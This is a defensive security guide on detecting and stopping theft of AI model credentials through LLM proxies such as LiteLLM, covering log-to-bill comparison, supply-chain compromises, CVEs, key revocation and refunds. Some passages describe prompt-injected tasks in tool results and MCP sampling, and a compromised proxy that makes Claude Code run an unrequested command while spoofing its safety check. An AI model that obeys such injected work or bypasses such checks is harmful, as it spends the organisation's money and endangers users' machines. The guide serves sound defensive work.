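A firewall can force machines on the organisation's network to use the proxy by blocking all other connections to model providers. This also stops a malicious local tool from calling a provider directly with a key it has found, but it doesn't stop a thief from using the key elsewhere. If the provider lets customers restrict a key to certain network addresses, the organisation should allow only the proxy's address. Laptops that leave the office need the same firewall rule on the device.

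The organisation should block model services in every cloud project except the one the proxy uses. The rule has to be set above the project level, so that an intruder who controls one project can't change it. An intruder who controls the whole cloud organisation could still remove the rule, so any change to it should trigger an alarm.

### Comparing the proxy's records with the bill

The provider records every call it charges for, including those that bypass the proxy, so comparing its records with the proxy's can reveal thefts that the proxy could not have logged.

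Token counts are a better first check than costs when comparing the proxy's records with the provider's, because the proxy calculates costs from its own price list, which can be wrong. LiteLLM reports that a badly formed entry in January 2026 made its software fall back to an old list for about 20 minutes. Users of older versions lost cost tracking for newer models, but their calls still went through. An error like this makes the costs differ but not the token counts, whereas calls that bypass the proxy make both differ.

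| What the comparison shows | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Usage in a project, region or service that the proxy doesn't use | A service that an intruder switched on, or a forgotten client | Who made the calls and who enabled the service |
| More tokens on the provider's record, under the proxy's own key | A copied provider key, or calls the proxy failed to record | Source addresses in the provider's log |
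| Matching tokens but different costs | A wrong price list | Current prices and discounts |
| Matching records, with usage higher than normal | A stolen proxy key, a compromised tool or a software fault | Usage by client, tool and type of token |
| Fewer tokens on the provider's record | A billing delay, or estimates for calls that failed | The same period again when the bill is complete |

A software fault can look much like theft. In July 2026, LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke prompt caching for Claude Code sessions on Bedrock. For customers who reported the problem, the share of input read from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled, although every request still returned a correct answer. A team that normally spent $1,000 a day could have paid an extra $6,000 to $12,000 over the six days before the fix. Counting cached and uncached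 tokens separately would have revealed the cause.

The comparison can detect smaller thefts when the provider's records are more detailed. Suppose an organisation makes 50,000 calls a day, costing $1,000 in total, and the proxy's cost estimate is normally within 2% of the bill. A thief who bypassed the proxy could use up to about $20 worth of calls a day without producing an unusual difference. If the provider supplies a log of individual calls, the administrator can match them one by one with the proxy's records. Twelve unmatched calls would need an explanation, even if they had cost only a few cents.

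Proxies often retry requests after an error, so the proxy has to record every attempt, not just each client request. Otherwise the provider's log will contain calls every day that are missing from the proxy's log, and staff will learn to ignore them.

The comparison is simpler if the proxy has a provider account or workspace that no other program uses, because any usage in the organisation's other accounts is then either a known exception or something to investigate. A daily comparison is still too slow to stop a theft like the one that supplied Jet Night.

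### LiteLLM's compromise in March 2026

The comparison is reliable only if the proxy's own records are accurate. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions became available at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes later. Their malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and environment variables, which is where many proxies keep their provider keys.

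Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the proxy and the software it needs, were not affected. The image uses fixed versions of its components and did not download the malicious packages. But some people could have installed LiteLLM unknowingly, because other AI software depends on it. The project told anyone who had installed or upgraded LiteLLM from PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check which version they had.

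The attackers appear to have got in through a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM's build process ran the scanner, Trivy, without pinning it to a specific version. A compromised copy ran in an environment that held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials, and the attackers stole them. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, responded by replacing the credentials, separating the stages of the build and starting to move to short-lived publishing credentials.

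Users also had trouble finding reliable information. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, notes that the public report of the problem was closed as "not planned" from the owner's GitHub account. FutureSearch thought attackers had very likely taken over that account. Hundreds of bots also filled the discussion with spam.

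Forty minutes was long enough to do a lot of damage. According to Help Net Security, the security company Hudson Rock later analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. That figure indicates how many organisations may have lost data, but not how many lost model credentials or paid for stolen calls.

### The second compromise, in October

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release system published another malicious version, 1.107.0. It was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Docker images containing it were available from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC, including under the tags "latest" and "main-stable". Older versions and the private release for enterprise customers were safe.

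The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. Automated build systems can download a package many times a day, so the number of affected organisations is probably much smaller.

The attack began with a mistake in May. LiteLLM's own analysis, as The Vanguard USA summarises it, describes these steps:

1. On 27 May, someone put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental platform for running agents.
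2. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key.
3. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and take a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner.
4. With the owner's access, the attacker obtained similar tokens from two engineers.
5. On 21 October, the attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it.

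IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that after March, LiteLLM began signing its images and restricted publishing to an account tied to one laptop in the office. But the team relaxed that restriction a few days before the attack so that two engineers could release fixes more often.

The signature didn't protect users either. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A valid signature shows which system produced a package, and the attacker controlled that system.

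The malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. It also tried to read provider credentials from the proxy's database. The security company Socket cautions that the code proves the attacker's intent but not that it worked on any particular proxy.

Customers who used the official Docker image were protected in March but exposed in October. Pinning the proxy to an exact version they had already checked would have protected them both times. So would waiting a day before installing any ordinary update, because both malicious releases were gone within hours.

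### Flaws that give an ordinary user control

Waiting has a cost, because some updates fix flaws that attackers are already using. In one of the thefts that Mandiant investigated, the intruder exploited CVE-2026-40217, a flaw in LiteLLM, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials, as Help Net Security reports. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw.)

OSV (2026), a public database of such flaws, seems to contradict this. According to its advisory, CVE-2026-40217 lets an attacker run code on the proxy but normally requires an administrator credential. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* offers an explanation. The company found two related flaws, one that let an ordinary user reach administrator functions and another that let a user become an administrator. Combined with CVE-2026-40217, they gave an ordinary user full control of the server, which stores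 the proxy's master key. The intruder Mandiant described may have used such a combination.

Researchers found several other flaws in 2026 that could give an attacker control of a LiteLLM proxy or its keys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed attackers were exploiting one of them in June.

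| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Access needed | First version with the full fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40217 and Obsidian's two related flaws | Run code on the server | An ordinary user's key | 1.83.14 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Run commands on the server | Any valid proxy key | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Take over the proxy | Any account | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Capture provider keys | Any account | 1.83.9 |
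| CVE-2026-48710 | Reach management functions without logging in | A network connection, in some configurations | 1.84.0 |

An attacker who combined the last flaw with CVE-2026-42271 didn't need a key. On an unpatched proxy, a stolen proxy key can give an attacker access to every provider key the organisation has, not just one client's budget.

Obsidian Security reported the three flaws on 19 February, and the complete fix arrived 65 days later, on 25 April. Waiting one more day for an ordinary update adds little to that delay. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the administrator should update at once or, if that isn't possible, block access to the vulnerable function.

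LiteLLM plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them, because attackers can use AI agents to work out an attack from a public patch. Organisations that use only the public version will have to update quickly when such a fix becomes public.

LiteLLM is popular and its code is public, so both researchers and attackers examine it closely. A less well-known gateway may have similar flaws that nobody has reported, so these cases don't show that LiteLLM is less secure than other gateways.

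### What an intruder gains from the proxy

An intruder who controls the proxy can take the provider keys and read everyone's prompts and answers. The intruder can also change the answers. In a demonstration by Obsidian Security, a changed answer made Claude Code run a command on a developer's machine that neither the developer nor the model had requested. The compromised proxy also altered the information that Claude Code's automatic safety check used, so the command appeared safe.

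After such a breach, the proxy's budgets and logs are no longer reliable. Comparing the logs with the bill will still reveal stolen provider keys if the intruder uses them outside the proxy. It may reveal nothing if the intruder sends calls through the proxy and records them under a busy client's name, because the logs and the bill will then contain the same calls. The proxy should therefore send a copy of each log entry to a separate system where the proxy can't edit it. This preserves the entries from before the breach, though an intruder can still falsify later ones.

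Limits at the provider also continue to work, as long as the proxy has no permission to change them. If an organisation that normally spends $30,000 a month has set a hard limit of $40,000 at the provider, an intruder can't spend more than that in a month. Under Anthropic's highest standard cap, the loss could approach $200,000. The intruder could still use up the $40,000 limit and stop everyone's work.

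The organisation can reduce this risk by giving the proxy a different provider key for each team or service, each with its own limit. An intruder who breaches the proxy can still take all of the keys, however. A separate proxy for experimental tools, with its own server and provider keys, gives stronger protection because a breach there doesn't expose the keys for production services.

Administrators should keep the proxy's management pages off the public internet and give few people access to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports advice from the security company Check Point to verify that limits on users' permissions work. An administrator can do this after each update by trying the management functions with an ordinary proxy key and confirming that every attempt fails.

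### Identifying the real requester

Even a secure proxy identifies a caller only by the credential sent with the call. If a thief uses a stolen proxy key, the proxy logs the call under the client that owns the key. An unfamiliar source address may reveal the theft, but not if the thief makes the call from the victim's machine.

Shared agents cause a similar problem without any theft. LiteLLM gives the example of a finance agent that serves several business units. If the agent makes all its calls with one proxy key, the log can't show which unit made each request. The client should therefore send the requester's identity with each one. The proxy should accept that identity only if the organisation's login system has signed it, since anyone with the proxy key could enter a colleague's name.

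A compromised tool is harder to identify because its work arrives in calls from a legitimate client. How much the proxy can record about the tool depends on the method:

- **Injected task.** Because each call includes earlier tool results, the prompt that reaches the proxy contains the stranger's task, usually along with the name of the tool that returned it. A proxy that stores prompts has this evidence even if the client adds no labels.
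- **MCP sampling.** The client may send the server's prompt separately from the user's conversation, so to the proxy it can look like any other call from that client. The client has to add the server's name, or the log won't contain it.

The client's code should label each call with a task identifier and the tool or MCP server that caused it. The model and the tools must not be able to change these labels, or a malicious tool could pass off its calls as another tool's. A thief with a copied proxy key can invent labels, but the administrator can check them against the client's records. A task identifier that the client never issued is strong evidence that someone else is using the key.

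An organisation can also route tool calls through a gateway. Priya and colleagues describe MCP gateways, which check the traffic between agents and MCP servers. If one proxy handles both model calls and tool calls, it can record which tool result came before each model call without relying on the client. Tools that the client starts directly on a developer's machine may still bypass it. The proxy would also have to hold the tools' credentials, so a breach would expose email, customer databases and other services as well as models.

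### Telling wanted work from unwanted work

A model call made in a LeechHijack attack passes the proxy's checks on keys, models and budgets, and a content filter is unlikely to block it if the attacker's task is an exam question.

The proxy is a convenient place to run a judge model because it already has every client's records. The proxy could also withhold a suspicious answer so that the client can't send it to the malicious tool, though the organisation would still pay for that answer.

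Checking every call this way would add more than a third to the cost of a typical agent step on GPT-6.2 Sol, even with the 3,000-token extracts suggested earlier. If each check took two seconds, an agent making 50 calls would take 100 seconds longer. False alarms would also interrupt legitimate work. For most deployments, it is better to let the calls through and review a filtered selection afterwards. Holding back answers makes more sense for a new tool that the organisation doesn't yet trust.

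The proxy can enforce some simpler rules without judging the work. If clients label MCP sampling requests, the proxy can reject those from servers that aren't on an approved list. It can also limit model calls per task, which would stop many loops. Neither rule would catch a single extra question in an ordinary tool result.

### Delay, outages and a large store of prompts

Every call through a proxy takes slightly longer. If the extra connection and checks take 50 milliseconds, an agent that makes 100 calls in sequence takes five seconds longer. Few users would notice that in a coding session, but the delay may matter in a voice assistant that has to answer immediately.

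Outages are more serious because they can stop every client at once. In April 2026, a brief database failure could freeze LiteLLM proxies for 30 to 120 seconds. The software managing their servers then treated them as crashed and shut them down. In September, a different fault caused thousands of errors for one customer. It occurred only when a supporting database was unavailable while the model provider was failing, which is when the customer would most want the proxy to switch providers.

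Whether a proxy improves reliability depends mainly on whether it can use a second provider. Suppose a provider works 99.5% of the time and a proxy works 99.9% of the time.

| Arrangement | Share of time working | Expected outage in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, no proxy | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| Proxy with one provider | 99.4% | 4.3 hours |
| Proxy with two providers | 99.9% | 0.7 hours |

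The last row assumes that the two providers fail independently and that switching always works. But real outages can overlap. Tech Trenches notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on 3 September 2026.

An organisation may want a backup for when the proxy fails, usually a provider key that clients can use directly. A thief could also use this key to bypass the proxy, so it should have a low usage limit, stay in secure storage until someone needs it, and trigger an alarm whenever anyone uses it. Staff should replace it after each use.

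The proxy's logs may be its most sensitive part, because they can hold every team's prompts and answers in one place. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that a logging fault could copy request headers, including API keys, into spending logs and monitoring systems. People with permission only to view costs could then have read the keys.

According to Help Net Security, LiteLLM first believed that the attacker in the October compromise had taken GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal proxy. LiteLLM had observed that Claude Code sometimes included a user's token in a response, which a proxy might then record. The company later warned that parts of its early account were wrong or incomplete, and its final analysis traced the attack to the master key from May. Administrators should still search proxy logs for credentials in the same way as agent transcripts.

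Storing token counts, costs, identities and labels separately from prompts and answers is safer, because fewer people need to see the text and the organisation can delete it sooner. But if the organisation keeps no text at all, an injected task may appear in the proxy's records only as slightly higher usage.

### Which thefts a proxy can catch

The table covers a setup in which the proxy stores prompts and answers, clients add no labels for tools or MCP servers, and no judge reviews the records.

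| Theft | Do the calls appear in the proxy's records? | Do the records identify the source? | Can the proxy stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen provider key | No, if the thief calls the provider directly | No, though the provider's bill may show which key it was | No. Someone has to revoke the key at the provider |
| Stolen proxy key | Yes | They name the client that owns the key. A new source address may point to the thief | Yes. Budgets limit the loss, and an administrator can delete the key |
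| MCP sampling | Yes, if the client sends its model calls through the proxy | They name the client but usually not the MCP server | Only by blocking or limiting the whole client |
| Injected task | Yes, including the task and the answer | They name the client, and the stored prompt usually names the tool | Rarely. A small task fits within the budget |
| Breached proxy | Not reliably, because the intruder can change the records or use the provider keys elsewhere | No | No. Limits at the provider can still cap the loss |

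## Stopping a theft and measuring the loss

Once someone notices a theft, the organisation has to end it quickly, without destroying evidence or shutting down more legitimate work than necessary. For a stolen credential, a sensible order is:

1. Confirm that the use is unwanted by asking the key's owner whether a new job explains it.
2. Preserve the records by copying call logs, administrative logs and transcripts to a place that the affected accounts can't change.
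3. Revoke the credential at the provider.
4. Disable the tool or client that exposed the credential, or it may expose the replacement too.
5. Look for accounts, keys and programs that the intruder created.
6. Check whether the intruder took any data.
7. Restore the service with a new credential and watch its usage.

The administrator shouldn't delay revoking a key to confirm the theft or copy the records. In the Jet Night case, a thief ran up nearly $1 million in charges in under eight hours, or roughly $2,000 a minute. At that rate, ten minutes spent trying to reach the key's owner would have cost the victim about $20,000. If the owner doesn't answer and the provider allows it, the administrator can deactivate the key without deleting it, then reactivate it if the alarm was false.

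Providers give different advice about whether to issue a new key before revoking the old one. Google Cloud generally recommends creating a new credential and deploying it everywhere before revoking the old one, to avoid an outage. AWS's *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity* gives a similar order. But Google Cloud's *Initial Access* says to revoke a service account key immediately if it has leaked in public. Replacing the key first makes sense if someone only suspects a leak. During an active theft, taking half an hour to deploy a new key could cost $60,000 at the Jet Night rate, so the administrator should revoke the old key first unless the outage would cost more.

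If an intruder has breached the central proxy, the administrator has to revoke every provider key it held.

### Why the old key keeps working

A configuration file only sets which key the client sends. The provider checks that key against its own records, so the old key works until someone revokes it there, as menow.fr points out.

Even then, the key may not stop working at once. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted a key in each of ten trials and kept sending requests with it. Google stated in its console that deleted keys could no longer make requests, but the keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. At $2,000 a minute, 16 minutes would cost up to $32,000. The loss might be lower because Google's servers rejected many of the requests, though a thief could keep resending them. Google first declined to fix the delay but reopened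 the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may now be shorter.

Temporary credentials need separate treatment, because some of them outlive the key that created them.

| Credential | How to stop it | How long it may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key, older type | Delete the key | 8 to 23 minutes in Leon's tests |
| Gemini API key, newer type | Delete the key | About a minute |
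| Google service account key | Disable or delete the key | About 5 seconds after deletion, but its access tokens survive |
| Google service account access token | Disable the account or deny its permissions | If nobody does either, up to 60 minutes, or 12 hours with an extended lifetime |
| Long-term Bedrock key | Deactivate, reset or delete the key | AWS gives no figure |
| Short-term Bedrock key | Deny permissions to the identity that created it, or end that identity's session | If nobody does either, up to 12 hours |

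AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* describes the Bedrock methods. On Google Cloud, denying permissions keeps the service account available for investigation. Disabling the account immediately cuts off every program that uses it. An administrator who disables it should wait at least 60 minutes before enabling it again, or longer if tokens have an extended lifetime, because a stolen token might still be valid.

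### What the intruder may have left or taken

Some intruders leave behind running programs as well as extra accounts. TechRadar quotes Google's description of an intruder who set up public reverse proxies and a backdoor that used a language model to decide which commands to run. Revoking the original key would not remove the proxies or the backdoor.

Google Cloud advises searching for everything the attacker did with the stolen identity during the incident, including actions taken by impersonating other accounts. AWS tells customers to check every region, even those they have never used, and to back up any resources they need as evidence before deleting them. After deleting a long-term Bedrock key, the administrator has to separately delete the user account that AWS created with it.

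If the theft began on a developer's machine, staff should clean the machine before the developer logs in again.

A large model bill can distract from a more serious data theft. In one case reported by Help Net Security, the intruder searched a data warehouse for passwords and sensitive columns and carried out storage operations linked to data theft. Even a key that only gives access to a model can expose information. Leon notes that a thief with a Gemini key may be able to download the customer's uploaded files and read cached conversations.

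The organisation may then have a legal duty to tell people. According to ITWeb, South African law requires it to notify the regulator and those affected as soon as reasonably possible if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an unauthorised person accessed personal information. Other countries have their own rules, so the legal team should join the response as soon as the logs show signs of such access.

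### Ending an injected task

Revoking keys doesn't end a theft like LeechHijack, where a tool's results contain work for someone else. The client will receive a new key, call the same tool and do the same work. Google Cloud's and AWS's instructions for compromised credentials don't cover this case. The administrator should instead:

1. Save the tool's code, version and settings, along with the transcripts.
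2. Remove the tool from every client and block it centrally so that nobody reinstalls it.
3. End open sessions that used the tool, because its earlier results remain in their context, and check any saved memory for instructions it planted.
4. Review the tool's past calls, starting from its installation, since nobody knows when the theft began.
5. Replace any credentials that the tool could have read, but only after removing it.

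For MCP sampling, the administrator should also look through the prompts the server sent and the answers it received, which may not appear in the main conversation.

The review will probably cost more than the stolen tokens. Suppose agents used the tool in 2,000 runs a day for 90 days, and the tool added a task to one run in ten. The 18,000 extra tasks would cost $252 at 1.4 cents each on GPT-6.2 Sol. Having the same model read a 3,000-token extract from each of the 180,000 runs would cost about $1,080. The review is still worthwhile if the tool handled confidential material, because the tool's inputs show what its publisher could have received. If the tool handled only public text, a sample may be enough to confirm the theft and estimate its size.

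### What delay costs

Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a theft smaller than Jet Night, from a company in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month. After its API key leaked in February 2026, the company received a bill of $82,314 for about two days of use, or roughly $29 a minute.

The table compares these two rates with that of the workspace described earlier, whose rate limits cap spending on uncached input and output at 50 cents a minute. The last row assumes that the theft starts at 1 a.m. and someone reads the notice at 9 a.m.

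| When the theft stops | Jet Night rate | Mexican company's rate | Limited workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes, automatically | $10,000 | $140 | $2.50 |
| After 1 hour, when a person responds | $120,000 | $1,700 | $30 |
| After 8 hours, the next morning | $960,000 | $13,700 | $240 |

A tight rate limit reduces losses more than a fast response does, because the rate-limited workspace loses less overnight than the Jet Night victim lost in ten seconds.

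The estimates assume a steady rate, but real thefts can come in bursts. CrowdStrike recorded a burst of nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, which would have ended before a stop at five minutes. If only a tenth of those requests had succeeded, they would have cost about $40,000 at the Jet Night average of about $2 a call.

The figures also leave out the time a revocation takes to work. An automatic stop that deletes an older Google API key after five minutes might allow another 16 minutes of use, which would raise the possible loss at the Jet Night rate from $10,000 to $42,000. The organisation should test its stop on a spare key and measure how long requests keep succeeding after the key is deleted.

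Applied to a whole weekend, the calculation gives an implausibly large loss. A thief spending $2,000 a minute from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday would run up more than $7.5 million in charges, well above any such theft on public record. A quota, a spending cap or the provider would probably stop most thefts sooner.

### When an automatic stop is worth the risk

Automatic stops can shut down legitimate services. Suppose each mistaken stop interrupts a customer service for half an hour and costs $5,000. At the Jet Night rate, stopping a theft after five minutes instead of an hour saves $110,000, the cost of 22 mistaken stops. If the organisation expects one such theft in ten years, automatic stops break even at about two mistaken stops a year.

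That is a much stricter standard than an alarm has to meet. One false alarm a day may be tolerable when a person checks it, but one mistaken stop a day would cost more than $1.8 million a year. The threshold for stopping a service should therefore be far higher than the threshold for alerting staff.

For a company that could lose only $29 a minute, the automatic stop saves about $1,600 compared with a person who responds within an hour, which is less than the cost of one mistaken stop. If nobody would respond until morning, the saving rises to about $13,600, so an automatic stop might be worth using only at night.

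Internal tools can have a lower threshold. If 20 developers who each cost $60 an hour lose their coding assistant for half an hour, the interruption costs at most $600, and probably less because they can do other work.

An organisation can also automatically lower a key's rate limit instead of blocking the key. If a service normally spends $2 a minute, capping its key at that rate would reduce an hour's loss from $120,000 to $120. The service may still suffer during a real theft, because the thief could use up most of the lowered limit. But a false alarm would do little harm, which makes this a good first response for a service that customers depend on.

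### What providers detect and block

AWS can attach a quarantine policy to a user whose credentials have leaked publicly or otherwise been compromised. According to AWS, the policy stops the user from calling Bedrock models, making agreements for new models, and creating users or access keys. It applies to the affected user, so an intruder who has already moved to another identity may be able to continue. It also blocks some ordinary operations, such as reading files from Amazon's storage service, so a legitimate program using the same identity may fail.

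By default, Google disables service account keys that it detects in public, and it also emails the project's owners. Neither this nor a search of public repositories will catch a key that malware copied from a private laptop.

A provider's warning can also come too late. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a family that runs a small tyre shop in Brazil reports a $14,000 bill. The warning about suspicious activity came two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear.

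A provider's precautions can also prolong an outage. One customer's forum post, *URGENT*, describes a service that stayed down after a theft of only €271.48. The customer had revoked the keys, but Google had flagged the project as compromised and the thief had used up the project's spending cap. In *API Access Blocked Due to Disputed Unauthorized Usage*, an OpenAI customer reports that a quota error made the account unusable during a review of disputed charges. An organisation that can't tolerate such an outage needs a second provider that it has already tested.

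### Who pays

The AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026) makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused the activity by breaking the agreement. Customers must also pay in full, without deducting amounts they dispute. AWS can suspend the account if they don't pay, so withholding a disputed amount could cause an outage.

An expert on AWS's support forum tells a victim that AWS may refund part of the charges but doesn't guarantee the full amount (*Urgent unauthorised access to AWS account security breach unexpected charges*).

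OpenAI's *Report Fraudulent ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges* says that the company must validate an unauthorised charge before it issues a refund. A customer whose account was compromised must also complete the necessary security steps. The policy covers purchases that a customer doesn't recognise, but it is less clear whether it covers credits that a customer bought legitimately and a thief then used with a stolen key.

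Several Google customers have described disputes over Gemini charges in 2026:

- **Unfamiliar services.** The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a customer who was charged $10,138 within minutes, mostly for video and image generation that the customer had never used. Google found no evidence of fraud and had not issued a refund when the article appeared.
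- **A hijacked project.** The customer behind *Massive Overbilling by Gemini API* says that Google denied a claim for $9,337 even though its own security team had confirmed the hijacking.
- **An old Maps key.** In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer blames the charges on a key created in 2018 for another Google service. The dispute was still open after more than two months.
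- **The company in Mexico.** It had received no reduction in its $82,314 bill by early March, according to Tech Newsday. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that paying the bill would bankrupt it.

These accounts can't show how often Google refuses refunds, because customers who get their money back have less reason to post about it. Most of the details also come from one side of the dispute.

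Responsibility is harder to assign in the disputes over old Maps keys. The Brazilian family says that a key meant for maps gained access to Gemini without warning. If so, the customer had left the key unrestricted, but Google had made it far more valuable to a thief. That customer would have a stronger case for a refund than one who had published a key meant for Gemini. According to the family's post, Google planned to enforce restrictions on such keys from 19 June, nine days after the theft.

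To support a claim, the organisation has to separate the thief's calls from its own. This was easy for the company in Mexico, which would normally have spent about $12 over two days. It is harder for an organisation whose legitimate bill varies by $100 from day to day, because subtracting an average day's spending could hide a theft of that size. The claim should list the disputed calls by key, model and time, and say when the organisation revoked access. OpenAI advises customers to report a compromise early because this can help limit the damage.

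The organisation's full loss also includes staff time and the cost of any outage, minus any refund from the provider. If three people each spend ten hours on the response at $60 an hour, their work costs $1,800, more than six times the cost of the stolen tokens in the earlier injected-task example. The victim of an injected task probably has a weaker claim to a refund, because its own client made every call with a valid credential.
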